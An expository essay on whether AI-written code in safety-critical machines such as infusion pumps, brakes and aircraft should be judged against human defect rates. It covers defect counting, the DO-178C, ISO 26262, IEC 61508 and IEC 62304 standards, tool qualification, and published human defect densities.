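# Human defect baselines for judging whether AI-written code is safe to deploy

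## Defects, failures and the question of a human baseline

A human defect baseline measures how many mistakes people leave in the code they write, or catch in the code they check. It provides a standard for judging AI-written code. It matters most to those who accept software for use in machines that can injure someone, such as aircraft, cars, medical devices and industrial plant. They have always accepted code with some mistakes in it, because hardly any practical process removes them all, but until recently people wrote nearly all of that code.

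Infusion pumps are bedside machines that push a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. One module of a pump's software calculates the motor speed from the volume and duration that a nurse enters. A coding agent is an AI system that plans, writes, runs and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. If a coding agent writes a new version of this module and it passes the manufacturer's tests, an engineer has to decide whether to put it in the pump. An engineer at a brake supplier may face the same decision about the code that turns pedal pressure into braking force.

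A natural test for AI-written code is whether it is as good as what the company's own people would have written. The company already ships their code, so a module with no more mistakes than theirs would seem to leave patients no worse off. The company's existing software would probably fail a stricter standard of no mistakes at all. The company also built its checks around human-written code. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) observe in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* that developers across the industry calibrated their review habits and tools on human-written code, and that these may target the wrong defects in machine-written code.

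Whether AI code is "as good as a person's" depends on which person is meant and what is counted. "Our own people" could mean a new graduate or a specialist with twenty years in medical devices. The unit of counting can also reverse the answer. Improta and colleagues took functions from open-source projects, had AI models write their own versions from the same descriptions, and found that the AI versions had roughly half as many lines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten human functions of 40 lines each contain four mistakes, and ten AI functions of 20 lines each contain three. The AI made fewer mistakes per function but more per thousand lines, 15 against 10.

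Published comparisons of AI-written and human code measure different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by about May 2026, many of the company's staff considered code by its model Claude roughly on a par with human code. They were judging whether another engineer could understand the code and build on it, not whether it contained mistakes. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) came closer to measuring mistakes. It examined merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase submitted for review before merging, and counted how many needed a later fix for a defect they had introduced. Within 30 days, 3.68% of agents' merged pull requests had received a verified fix, compared with 2.34% of people's.

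That 2.34% is a proper human baseline because it was measured on human work in a similar setting over the same months. Comparing only within the same repositories, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues estimated that the odds of a follow-up fix were 1.62 times as high for agents as for humans (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The pull requests date from the first half of 2025 or just before, and agents have improved a good deal since. The count of follow-up fixes also includes only mistakes that somebody noticed and repaired within a month, so it misses the unnoticed ones that the pump engineer would want to know about.

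### From a mistake to harm

A mistake by the code's author can introduce a defect, which engineers also call a fault. A defect is something in the code that can make the program behave differently from how its designers intended. A failure is an event in which the running program does the wrong thing. A failure can then cause harm. Any of these steps can happen without leading to the next, and this is common.

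Suppose the pump's software stores volumes in tenths of a millilitre. To find the hourly rate, the module multiplies the volume by 60 and divides by the number of minutes. It stores the product in a 16-bit variable, which can hold whole numbers up to 65,535 and then starts again from zero. This is a defect, because the specification says that the module must handle volumes up to 1,000 ml. But the pump takes syringes of 50 ml at most, so the largest product it computes is 500 × 60 = 30,000, which fits. Thousands of these pumps could run for decades without this defect causing a failure, and every test that uses a real syringe volume will pass.

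Then the company reuses the module in a pump that takes one-litre bags. A nurse sets the pump to deliver 1,000 ml over eight hours, which should give 125 ml an hour. The multiplication yields 600,000, but the variable keeps only 10,176 of it. The code divides that by 480 minutes and runs the pump at 2.1 ml an hour. This is a failure, although nobody has changed the code. Whether harm follows depends on what is in the bag, and on whether an alarm sounds or the nurse sees that the bag is still full.

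The number of defects in a program does not determine how often it fails. The failure rate is roughly the sum, over all the defects, of how often use triggers each one. Ten defects that each cause one failure in 100 million hours of operation together cause one failure in 10 million hours. A single defect that causes a failure every thousand hours makes the program fail ten thousand times as often. Estimating harm also requires weighting each defect's failure rate by the chance that a failure hurts someone. An author who makes fewer mistakes than a colleague may still be more dangerous if those mistakes are in the calculations used for every patient's treatment.

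Engineers still count defects because they can do so before release, when a new module has no operating record. Safety standards address harm through integrity levels, which grade software by the harm its failure could cause. Developers must produce more evidence for software with a higher grade. Code that controls braking or drug delivery usually ranks at or near the top of the scale, and code that draws a settings menu near the bottom.

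### Counting what goes in and what gets through

Defect density is the number of defects found per thousand lines of code (KLOC). A 5,000-line module with 40 known defects has a density of 8 per KLOC. A team that searches harder will record a higher density for the same code, so a low density can mean either that the code has few defects or that the team didn't search thoroughly.

Detection yield is the share of the defects present that a review, test or tool finds. Reviewers who catch 12 defects out of 20 have a yield of 60%. In ordinary work, nobody knows the total number of defects. Researchers can plant a known number, though planted defects may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Or they can wait and add the defects that later checks and users find to those the reviewers caught. This second method overstates the yield, because a defect like the one in the syringe pump may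 never come to light and so never be counted.

What the pump engineer cares about is the number of remaining defects, those still in the code after all checks, at the moment of release. It follows from the other quantities:

remaining defects = defects introduced × the share each check misses

The multiplication runs over every check in turn. Take a module of 5,000 lines whose author introduces 20 defects per KLOC, or 100 in all. Let review miss 40% of them, and let testing miss half of what review leaves:

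100 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 remaining defects

These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The identity is true by definition, provided that each check's yield refers only to the defects that reach it. Yields measured separately may not combine this way. If testing alone would find 50 of the 100 defects, but all 50 are among the 60 that reviewers have already caught, testing adds nothing and 40 defects remain.

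The same identity shows why comparing the number of defects each author introduces cannot settle the matter alone. Suppose the coding agent introduces 80 defects where a person would have introduced 100, but reviewers, whose experience is with human mistakes, miss 60% of the agent's defects and 40% of the person's. If testing still catches half of the remaining defects in each case, 24 of the agent's defects and 20 of the person's reach the patient's bedside. The agent's code then has more defects at release, even though it had fewer when it was written. Whether reviewers do miss a larger share of defects in AI-written code is an empirical question, but that share affects the result as much as the number of defects introduced.

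The number of defects introduced is density multiplied by length, so the amount of code matters too. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this overstates the real gain in productivity. At equal density, that still means eight times as many defects to catch, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. It is less clear whether an AI system writes more code than a person for the same job. Improta and colleagues found that models wrote shorter functions than people did. Robbes, Matricon, Degueule and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, found that coding agents make larger contributions than people do. Both findings can be right, because Improta and colleagues asked models for single functions from a short description, while Robbes and colleagues observed whole changes in working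 projects.

### What counts as AI-written code

The term "AI-written" now covers code produced in several ways. An assistant may complete the line a programmer is typing. A programmer may describe a function in words and accept the model's version. A coding agent may take a one-sentence instruction, edit a dozen files, run the tests and submit a pull request. Much code is produced by a combination of these methods, with people rewriting parts of it along the way.

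Estimates of how much code AI writes depend on what is counted. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports a survey, conducted between May and July 2026, that asked more than 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they attributed 47% of it to agents alone, 38% to themselves with some AI assistance, and 27% to themselves with no AI. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents chose from ranges.) Google and Anthropic report higher shares. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines it merged to production as of May 2026.

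The use of coding agents in public code is also rising quickly. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March. The figures come from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on platform activity. GitHub treats the share as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects. The share is lower when counted by project. In February 2026, Robbes and colleagues found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of about 128,000 GitHub projects. That sample included projects of all kinds, and adoption was still increasing. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents had built a large proportion of newly created projects almost entirely.

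These figures measure different things. GitHub counts code by who wrote the first draft, regardless of what happens to it afterwards, while Anthropic counts lines and JetBrains relies on developers' own estimates. A reasonable reading is that agents now write about half of new professional code, and considerably more at the companies that build them.

Mixed authorship also makes it harder to compare defects in AI-written and human-written code. Sawada and others, cited by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, followed 508 agent-generated files and found that people made 83.2% of the commits (individual saved changes). But when Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined pull requests that repaired agents' earlier work, they found that agents had usually written every commit. A file that an agent starts may therefore become largely a person's work or remain the agent's, and a label that records only who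 wrote the first draft doesn't distinguish between the two.

None of these counts isolates software for aircraft, cars or medical devices. The closest indication is programming language, since much of that software is written in C or C++. JetBrains found that developers who work mainly in those two languages still write 38% of their code by hand, the highest share of any language group. A baseline needs code written without AI, which is becoming harder to find. One in five developers in the JetBrains survey writes no code without AI help. Anthropic notes that the lines it does not attribute to Claude include automatically generated material, so they cannot all be treated as human work. A company that wants to know how many defects its own people introduce without AI may have to go back to code they wrote several years ago.

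## Choosing which humans to compare with, and how good is good enough

Safety standards already specify what evidence software needs before it goes into a dangerous machine, so any human baseline has to be compatible with them. Four standards cover most of these machines: DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for cars, IEC 61508 for industrial equipment and IEC 62304 for medical devices. None of them sets a permitted defect density or requires more or less evidence just because an AI wrote the code.

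### How the standards grade software

Each standard sorts software into integrity levels, under its own names.

| Standard | Levels, lowest to highest | What determines the level | One thing the highest level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (aircraft) | E, D, C, B, A | How badly a failure would affect the aircraft and the people aboard | Tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself |
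| ISO 26262 (cars) | QM, then ASIL A to D | Severity of harm, how often the situation arises, whether the driver could still keep control | A strong recommendation of that same kind of testing |
| IEC 61508 (industry) | SIL 1 to 4 | How far the safety function must reduce the risk | A strong recommendation of formal methods (mathematical specification and proof) |
| IEC 62304 (medical devices) | Class A, B, C | How serious an injury the software could contribute to | A detailed design for every unit of the software |

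In aviation, engineers work out what would happen to the aircraft if a function such as pitch control failed, and the severity of that outcome determines the software level. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for Level A, 26 for Level D and none for Level E. The objectives include checking that the source code complies with the detailed requirements and that tests cover those requirements. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), which explains how the agency applies the standard, tells developers to satisfy every objective for the level and produce records showing that they have.

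ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 list methods in tables, and how strongly they recommend each one depends on the safety integrity level. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who built a system for proving properties of AI-generated Java, say these two standards and DO-178C all demand structured, traceable evidence that the code satisfies its safety requirements.

Some of this regulation does contain failure rates, but they are not allowances for software defects. Aviation authorities expect a catastrophic failure of a large airliner's system less than once in a billion flight hours. Under IEC 61508, a SIL 3 function in continuous use may fail dangerously between once in 10 million and once in 100 million hours. These figures apply to the whole function, and engineers calculate them mainly from random hardware failures. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate for the software.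 Under IEC 62304, a manufacturer deciding the class of a pump's software must assume that the software will fail, so even an excellent defect record would not move it to a lower class.

Authorship does matter in the standards in two ways. First, 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A require verification by someone other than the author. Second, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 require companies to show that the people who do safety work have the right skills and training. Neither standard has an equivalent requirement for a language model, which holds no qualifications and may behave differently after an update.

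NASA's software project requirement *SWE-146* calls for checking auto-generated source code with the same standards and processes as hand-written code. An earlier version required only that projects verify the generated code. Project managers must also describe the limits within which the project may use generated code, a planning step that hand-written code doesn't require.

A company's good record with human authors may not carry over to a coding agent. The FAA lets companies keep using processes they set up under DO-178B, the previous version of the standard, if those processes have already produced software for a certified product at the same level or higher. One condition is that the development environment has not changed significantly. Replacing a team of programmers with a coding agent would probably count as a significant change.

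### When a code-writing model needs qualification

DO-178C covers software that writes software through tool qualification, which means gathering enough evidence about a tool to rely on its output. A developer needs to qualify a tool only when it replaces, shortens or automates an activity that the standard requires and nobody verifies its output. Generators that turn control diagrams into C by fixed rules are a typical case. A company that qualifies such a generator can skip some of the checks on the C.

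According to *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013), the committee that drafted DO-330, the companion standard on tools, wanted to encourage automation, provided that tools were at least as dependable as the manual processes they replaced. That condition amounts to a human baseline, but DO-330 does not require anyone to measure how dependable the manual process was. Instead, it relies on five qualification levels, each with objectives for how a tool's makers specify, build and test it.

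A tool whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software can insert a defect directly, so for Level A software it needs qualification level 1, the strictest. A tool that only checks code can at worst miss a defect, so it needs level 4 or 5. Pothon explains that even level 4 requires a description of everything the tool does and verification that the tool complies with it. It is hard to see how anyone could write such a description for a model that learned to program from examples.

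*Introduction AI based tooling* (2026) similarly concludes that a human must stay in the loop until the standard changes, because AI results are probabilistic and fit poorly with a qualification process built around predictable tools. The presentation comes from the June 2026 workshop of ELISA, a project to make Linux usable in safety-critical systems.

Under Part 8 of ISO 26262, whether a software tool needs qualification depends partly on the checks that follow it. The engineer first considers whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce a defect, as a malfunction of a code-writing model plainly could. The engineer then judges how likely later steps are to catch the error. High confidence that they will catch it gives the tool confidence level 1, which requires no qualification. Low confidence gives it level 3, and the company must then qualify the tool, for example by validating it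 against its requirements. So an engineer who puts a coding agent at level 1 is claiming that the company's reviews and tests will catch the agent's mistakes.

IEC 61508 sorts tools into three classes. Text editors are T1, test tools are T2, and tools whose output can end up in the running program, such as compilers, are T3. A coding agent fits the T3 definition. Users of a T3 tool need either evidence that it does what its documentation describes or effective measures against the errors it may introduce. IEC 62304 has no such classes, and medical manufacturers validate their tools under general quality-system rules.

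In practice, a company that uses a coding agent for high-integrity software leaves the agent unqualified and verifies everything it produces. Seres (2025) recommended this approach, with full traceability and review, in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, a talk from the company Astra Labs. The approach is lawful and sensible, but it relies entirely on checks that engineers developed while reading and testing one another's code.

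### What regulators have said since 2025

Regulators have written much more about AI that runs inside a machine than about AI that writes the machine's ordinary code. In June, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) released for comment a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and advanced automation. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance* recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical applications unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case, but it too is mainly about AI systems in operation.

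EASA (2026) made the clearest statement that bears on coding agents in a paper it presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. It says AI tools may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. If a safety-related activity relies on unverified output, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA adds that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, and that placing a human in the loop is not enough by itself. This applies the existing logic of DO-178C to a new kind of tool, and the paper does not mention defect rates or human performance.

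In its July 2026 article *BWB and AI*, the consultancy JDA Solutions found no FAA rule or advisory circular for assessing an aircraft designed with AI. It expected the FAA to hold AI-generated design data to the existing requirements.

The US Department of Defense's undated draft *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation* is stricter. It advises against using generative AI to write executable logic for software tied to life, safety or weapons, though AI may help review logs and documentation. It also says that human-written code needs the same validation as AI-written code. The draft leaves autonomous agents to later guidance.

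More specific rules are coming. ELISA's *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026) notes that the draft of ISO 22440, a standard on functional safety and AI, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. It also lists ED-324/ARP6983, a joint European and American aviation document, for publication at the end of 2026.

### Which people to compare with

The standards don't prevent a company from using a human baseline as additional evidence, or as its own test of whether to let agents write safety-related code. A company that does this has to choose which humans to compare the agents with.

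Most published comparisons, including the studies of functions and pull requests by Improta, Takerngsaksiri and their colleagues, use ordinary programmers, because researchers can freely study public repositories. For a brake supplier, this comparison is useful mainly for ruling agents out. An agent that makes more mistakes than ordinary open-source contributors should not write braking software, but making fewer is not enough to qualify it, because the supplier might never have let those contributors work on brakes.

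The team that would otherwise do the work is a better comparator for most decisions, because the comparison shows what would change if the company used the agent. But a careless team sets a low bar, so the weakest suppliers would find it easiest to justify AI code. The team may also use AI already, in which case the agent is being compared with people using AI assistants. Defect rates also vary widely between engineers on the same team. A company that accepts code from its least careful qualified engineer already tolerates more defects than the team's average suggests, so requiring the agent to match that average is somewhat stricter than it sounds.

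A third option is the best safety-critical practice, that of the few organisations that have achieved very low defect densities through slow and expensive methods. This comparator shows what is possible and suits a regulator who wants the whole industry to improve. However, many products now in use would fail it, so a company could end up rejecting AI code that is better than the code it would ship instead. The low densities also result from the whole process, including requirements work, inspection and testing, so it is unfair to compare an agent working without that process to people who have it.

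### Comparing code at the same stage

The stage at which defects are counted can matter more than the choice of people. In the earlier invented example, review and testing took a module from 20 defects per KLOC to 4. Suppose that this module is typical of the team, and that an agent's code has 12 per KLOC when submitted. The agent's code then has three times as many defects as the team's released code, but 40% fewer than the team's first drafts. The comparison with released code is unfair because only the team's code has been reviewed and tested. If review and testing removed the same share of defects from the agent's code, it would end up with 2.4 per KLOC.

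The opposite mistake is also possible, because an agent's first draft may already have been tested. Coding agents usually run the available tests and fix what fails before they submit anything. If this agent has already run the team's test suite, running it again will find nothing. Review then cuts its 12 defects to 4.8 and testing removes none, so its code has more defects at release than the team's, which has 4. A fair comparison therefore has to count defects after both sides' code has been through the same checks, whoever ran them.

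Passing tests is a poor substitute for review. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied AI-generated pull requests that had passed a popular benchmark's automated tests. LeadDev reported that the projects' maintainers would have rejected between half and two-thirds of them, depending on the model. Maintainers reject code for style and project conventions as well as defects, so these rates do not measure defect density, but they do show that acceptance depends on much more than passing automated tests.

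Defects in human and AI code also have to be counted the same way. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) compared unreviewed AI-written functions with production code already shipped by AUMOVIO, a German automotive supplier. The test set had 574 functions in C and 248 in C++. Automated checkers looked for patterns that broke rules modelled on automotive coding standards. Human C code averaged 2.45 violations per function, while the best AI configuration averaged 1.22, and every model tested did better than the engineers.

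But Zinovyeva and colleagues attributed the result to the checkers rather than to better code. The models added a check for missing data to nearly every function. The engineers often left it out because another part of the program already guaranteed that the data would be there, and a tool that looks for patterns inside one function cannot detect that. Extra checks also take up memory and complicate timing in a small controller. On the C++ coding rules, which put more weight on the company's own conventions, the engineers did best, with 0.84 violations against 1.25 for the best model. The researchers did not compile or test any of the functions. The models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, are also well behind current ones, though using a better model would not fix the flaws in the measure.

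*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. When such a test includes a human baseline, the standard requires evaluators to report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions and resources they had, and any differences between the human and AI tests. For code, this means giving the humans and the AI the same specification, codebase access and tools, then having reviewers search both sets of code equally hard for defects, without knowing which is which.

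The number of people and the amount of code matter because small baselines are very uncertain. If a 5,000-line module has 10 known defects, its density is 2 per KLOC. Even if defects arise independently and at random, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 1 to 3.7. One module by one engineer can't establish a team's usual defect rate, let alone the rate for programmers in general. When a baseline isn't feasible, *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks for an explanation and some other reference point, such as a documented expert judgement. A baseline may not be feasible for a company that has no code left from before its programmers used AI.

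### Rules for how good is good enough

Safety engineers had rules for accepting new systems long before AI wrote code. EN 50126, the European railway standard, describes three of them. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", requires a new transport system to carry no more overall risk than an equivalent existing one. ALARP, or "as low as reasonably practicable", comes from British law and requires a company to take every further precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Minimum endogenous mortality sets an absolute limit. It takes the death rate of the age group least likely to die, roughly 2 in 10,000 a year, and allows one technical system to add no more than about a twentieth of that.

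These rules can give different answers for the same software. Suppose a fleet of infusion pumps runs for 30 million hours a year. The existing software fails dangerously once in 10 million hours, or three times a year. A fully checked, agent-written version fails dangerously once in 12 million hours, or 2.5 times a year.

Under GAMAB, the new version is acceptable, assuming that its failures are no more harmful. Under ALARP, the company must still consider what else it could do to reduce the risk. Suppose a separate test team would cost £300,000 and halve the failures, preventing 10 over an eight-year product life. If one failure in 20 is fatal, the team would prevent half a death on average. At £2 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £1 million, so the company must pay for the tests.

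Neither the old nor the new software meets an absolute target of at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Both would meet a looser target of one in 5 million hours, but so would an AI version considerably worse than the software it replaced.

GAMAB resembles parity with human programmers but differs in three ways. First, it compares risk, so defects matter only for the harm they could cause. Second, it applies to the whole system. A mechanical limiter on the pump can make a module with more defects acceptable by making those defects harmless, and a module with fewer defects can still fail if the new design gives software a job that hardware used to do. Third, it compares the new system with a finished product that has been through all its checks, not with a programmer's first draft.

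Other regulators make similar comparisons. Many infusion pumps reach the US market because the manufacturer has shown that they are substantially equivalent to a pump already on sale. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts alternatives to DO-178C if they ensure an equivalent level of software safety, so the comparison is with a process, regardless of who writes the code.

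### The case for parity

Suppose that an agent's module and an engineer's module would each have 20 remaining defects of similar severity. Rejecting the agent's module would exchange 20 defects for 20 others, leaving the ward no safer, and give up whatever the agent would have saved. Some of that saving may affect safety. If the agent can correct a known defect in one week and the team needs eight, using the agent means patients spend seven fewer weeks connected to the faulty version. Requiring AI code to be much better than human code would keep human-written defects in use while the company waited for better AI code. DO-330's aim that tools be as dependable as the manual work they replace is based on the same reasoning.

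One reply is that regulators never agreed to 20 defects. They agreed to a process carried out by people with particular training, and the remaining defects were a by-product that few companies counted. Society's tolerance of human-written software therefore doesn't establish that it would tolerate the same number of defects from another source. This is true, but it doesn't show that equal risks deserve unequal treatment. The stronger objection is practical, because a company that has never measured its human defect rate can't show that an agent matches it, and an engineer's impression that the agent is "about as good as us" is no substitute for that measurement.

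A parity standard should also account for uncertainty. A company usually knows more about software its own people wrote, because it has run that software for years, than about code from a model released last month. If the two estimated defect rates are equal but the agent's is much less certain, the agent's true rate has a greater chance of being several times worse than estimated. This is a reason to require the agent to beat the human rate by a margin until evidence accumulates, and to repeat the comparison when the model changes.

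### The case for a stricter bar

One argument for requiring more than parity is that, at equal defect density, more code means more defects. If people would write a module in 5,000 lines with 4 remaining defects per KLOC, it has 20 defects. An agent that uses 8,000 lines for the same module has to get down to 2.5 per KLOC to match that total, which is still parity, but measured per module. If the agent writes more modules for more products, total defects rise along with total benefits, as they would if the company hired more engineers. The volume argument is strongest when the number of reviewers stays the same, because each reviewer then has less time per line and is likely to catch a smaller share of the defects.

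Shared errors are a better argument. Imagine 100 models of pump, each with a 1% chance of containing a defect that stops it on a certain date. If 100 separate teams made their mistakes independently, the chance that ten or more models would stop together is less than one in ten million. If one AI wrote the date routine for all of them and makes the same mistake everywhere, there is a 1% chance that all 100 stop at once. On average one model stops in either case, but a hospital can borrow replacements for one model and not for all 100. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family may miss the same defect, and that code that breaks the rules may spread through reuse.

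Human code is not independent either. Programmers learn from the same textbooks, copy the same examples and build on the same operating systems and libraries, so the example of 100 teams above makes the industry's errors look more independent than they are. A mistake that many products share is also easier to track down once somebody finds it. How strongly AI models' errors coincide is an empirical question that belongs with the evidence on independent checks. If they coincide strongly, lowering the defect rate of each module helps only in part. Using different models, or people, for backup systems and for checking would address the problem more directly. Comparing AI and human code module by module will not reveal this risk, because it comes from errors shared across many products.

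Accountability is the third reason people give for a stricter bar. An engineer who writes a dangerous defect can explain the reasoning behind it, learn from the investigation and lose the right to do such work, whereas a model faces no such consequences. However, legal responsibility for a product rests mainly with the company that makes it, whether a person or a model wrote the code. The FAA likewise tells applicants that they are responsible for carrying out the planned activities and producing the evidence. A company can therefore keep someone accountable by naming an engineer who owns each AI-written module and has the authority to reject it.

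The author's knowledge is harder to replace. An AUMOVIO engineer who leaves out a check because another module guarantees the data can say so when a reviewer asks. An agent can also give an explanation, but the reviewer may have to check independently whether it is true. This is a reason to require written justifications and more thorough review of AI-written code, but not to require that its defect density be lower by any particular amount.

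### The case for dropping the comparison

The standards themselves suggest judging each module on its own evidence instead of its author's defect rate. That rate describes a large body of code, and even a very good engineer sometimes writes a bad function. If the company has traced every line to a requirement, tested every requirement and examined every branch, the author's average seems to add little. CSET's *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, says organisations should evaluate all code for security before use, regardless of who or what wrote it.

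Machine-checked proof strengthens this position because a proof that a module meets its specification holds no matter who wrote the code. Wei and colleagues have already used failed proofs to guide a language model towards code that passes. Proof would also have exposed the overflow in the pump's volume calculation, which tests with real syringes could never trigger.

But most safety-critical code has no such proof, and evidence short of proof lets some defects through. Checks that together catch 95% of defects leave 5 in a module that started with 100 and 15 in one that started with 300, even if both modules meet every objective. The author's defect rate therefore still affects the risk.

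DO-178C assumes that meeting its objectives gives enough confidence in software's safety, but it leaves the argument for this implicit. An FAA report set out to write that argument down. The experience behind the assumption comes very largely from software that people wrote, or that conventional generators produced by fixed rules. If AI-written code contains different mistakes, or more of them, the same completed checklist may be weaker evidence of safety, and only a comparison with human code can show whether it is.

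For software at the higher integrity levels, matching human defect rates can't replace the evidence that the standards require, because no regulator accepts it as a substitute. The human comparison should be used to test whether that evidence is as good a sign of safety for an agent's code as it was for a person's. It should compare the agent with the team that would otherwise have written the module, counting the defects that remain after the same checks and weighting them by the harm they could do. Formal proof reduces the need for this comparison but doesn't remove it, because a proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. If the specification gives the wrong maximum dose, a program proved correct will still apply that limit.

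## How many defects human-written code contains

Published defect densities for human-written code range from more than 100 defects per thousand lines of code to less than 0.1. Much of that spread depends on when the defects were counted, which could be at any stage from first drafts to code already in use.

### First drafts and code under test

The largest set of first-draft figures comes from a training course run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, in which programmers log their own defects. Watts Humphrey, who worked there, reported the results in a column that SEI (2009) reprinted. The 810 experienced developers wrote more than 8,000 programs and introduced an average of 120.8 defects per thousand lines of code, about one in every eight lines. The best tenth averaged 28.9, and the best 1%, about eight people, averaged 11.2. O'Reilly's *Projecting Defects*,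 a textbook chapter, gives a typical range of 50 to 250 for experienced engineers.

The average of 120.8 defects per KLOC is a poor baseline for a coding agent. Humphrey's count starts before the programmer has compiled anything, so it includes typing errors that a compiler would reject in seconds. An agent that compiles its code before submitting it has already removed those errors. Rod Chapman (2021), who taught the course at the engineering firm Altran, was unsure how much the data meant, because each person wrote eight or ten small programs alone. In an exchange with Martyn Thomas (2021), Derek Jones objected that the averages covered only detected defects, with no record of the effort spent detecting them. A programmer who doesn't look for defects will log none, so some of the best scores may reflect careless logging as well as skill.

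Humphrey also wrote that most large programs still have 10 to 20 defects per KLOC when they enter system testing, but gave no dataset for that range. *Algorithm-driven Development* (2026) reports a lower density for an industrial program of 22,444 lines. Testers found 110 defects before release, or 4.90 per KLOC, and only 2 more came to light afterwards, or 0.089 per KLOC. With just two defects, the post-release figure is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.32 per KLOC.

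### Industry averages after release

Engineers often quote a range of 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of code (KLOC) for delivered software. It comes from Steve McConnell's programming handbook *Code Complete*. *Defects Density*, by yegor256, quotes the 2004 wording. An older version, repeated in a tester's blog post, *Bugs per lines of code* (2007), gives 15 to 50. McConnell presents the range as "industry average experience", a summary of what others had reported. He gives no sample of his own that anyone could check, so the lower figures in the later version don't show that programmers improved.

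The best traceable evidence comes from a review by Shah (2014), *Empirical Characterization of Software Quality*, which screened 3,774 papers and found 19 with usable counts of defects found after release. These papers covered 109 projects, with a median of 4.3 defects per thousand lines of code (KLOC) and a mean of 7.47. Individual projects ranged from 0.05 to nearly 50, and 89 of them fell within McConnell's range of 1 to 25. Shah excluded one further project, with 120 defects per KLOC, as an outlier. Including it would raise the mean to about 8.5 but barely change the median, so the median is the safer summary.

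Shah warns that hardly any of these papers explain how they measured code size or what they counted as a defect. Companies whose code has many defects are also less likely to publish their figures, so the typical defect density may be higher than reported.

An international survey of 104 projects, reported by eWeek, produced much lower medians: 0.40 defects per KLOC in the United States, 0.26 in India, 0.23 in Europe and elsewhere, and 0.02 in Japan. Even the American median is less than a tenth of the one in Shah's review, although both sources draw on about a hundred real projects. A company that used the survey as its baseline would therefore set its coding agent a target at least ten times as strict as if it had used the review.

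At the other extreme, Symons argues that error rates are about one or two per hundred lines (10 to 20 per KLOC) whatever the application, and stay near one per hundred even after thorough testing. *Quality of Open Source Systems from Product Metrics Perspective* (2015) lists older estimates of similar size, 23 per KLOC from Akiyama and 12 from Chulani. But more than half of the projects in Shah's review had fewer than 5 known defects per KLOC, which is hard to reconcile with a constant rate unless users had missed most of the defects.

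Many of the averages in circulation come from Capers Jones, a consultant who has collected company data for decades. In one set that Humphrey reproduces, organisations at the lowest of five grades of process maturity delivered 7.5 defects per KLOC, and those at the highest 1.05. Jones prefers to count defects per function point, a unit of what software does for its users, and calls lines of code a bad metric in *Software Quality Metrics* (2012). According to Java Code Geeks, Jones's US average is 5 defects per function point, of which companies remove 85% before release, and a function point takes 50 to 55 lines of Java. That works out at about 14 or 15 delivered defects per KLOC, roughly twice Jones's figure for the least mature organisations. The gap may be partly because the 5 defects include mistakes in requirements, designs and user documents.

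DevelopSense's *Facts and Figures in Software Engineering Research (Part 2)* found that Jones had shown the same unchanged table of US defect averages in talks from 2000 to 2013. One of Jones's books defines its figures as the number of defects found, while a later edition defines them as the probable number. Jones also wrote that such data are "clearly biased", because very few companies track defects precisely enough. The averages are a weak basis for a safety decision because outsiders can't trace them to particular projects.

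Some other familiar figures have even less evidence to support them. A lecture slide from Hofstra University's *Software Engineering* gives 25 bugs per thousand lines of code for standard software and 2 for good software, without a source. Coverity, which sells a tool that scans code for defects, has published densities below 1 per thousand lines for open-source projects. The origin of those counts is clear, but they include only the patterns that the tool recognises, so they aren't comparable with counts of defects that testers or users found.

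### Safety-critical projects

A brake or pump manufacturer needs figures from software more like its own. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) reports what independent analysts found in British military aircraft software, including flight controls, engine controls and anti-skid brakes. The analysts studied the code without running it and counted anomalies, a broader category than defects that includes things like code that can never run. Programs in C averaged between 26 and 167 anomalies per thousand lines of code, and programs in Ada averaged 25. Programs in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that tools can check rigorously, averaged 4.

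About 1% of all the anomalies had safety implications. If that share applies to the Ada programs, they had about one safety-related anomaly in every 4,000 lines.

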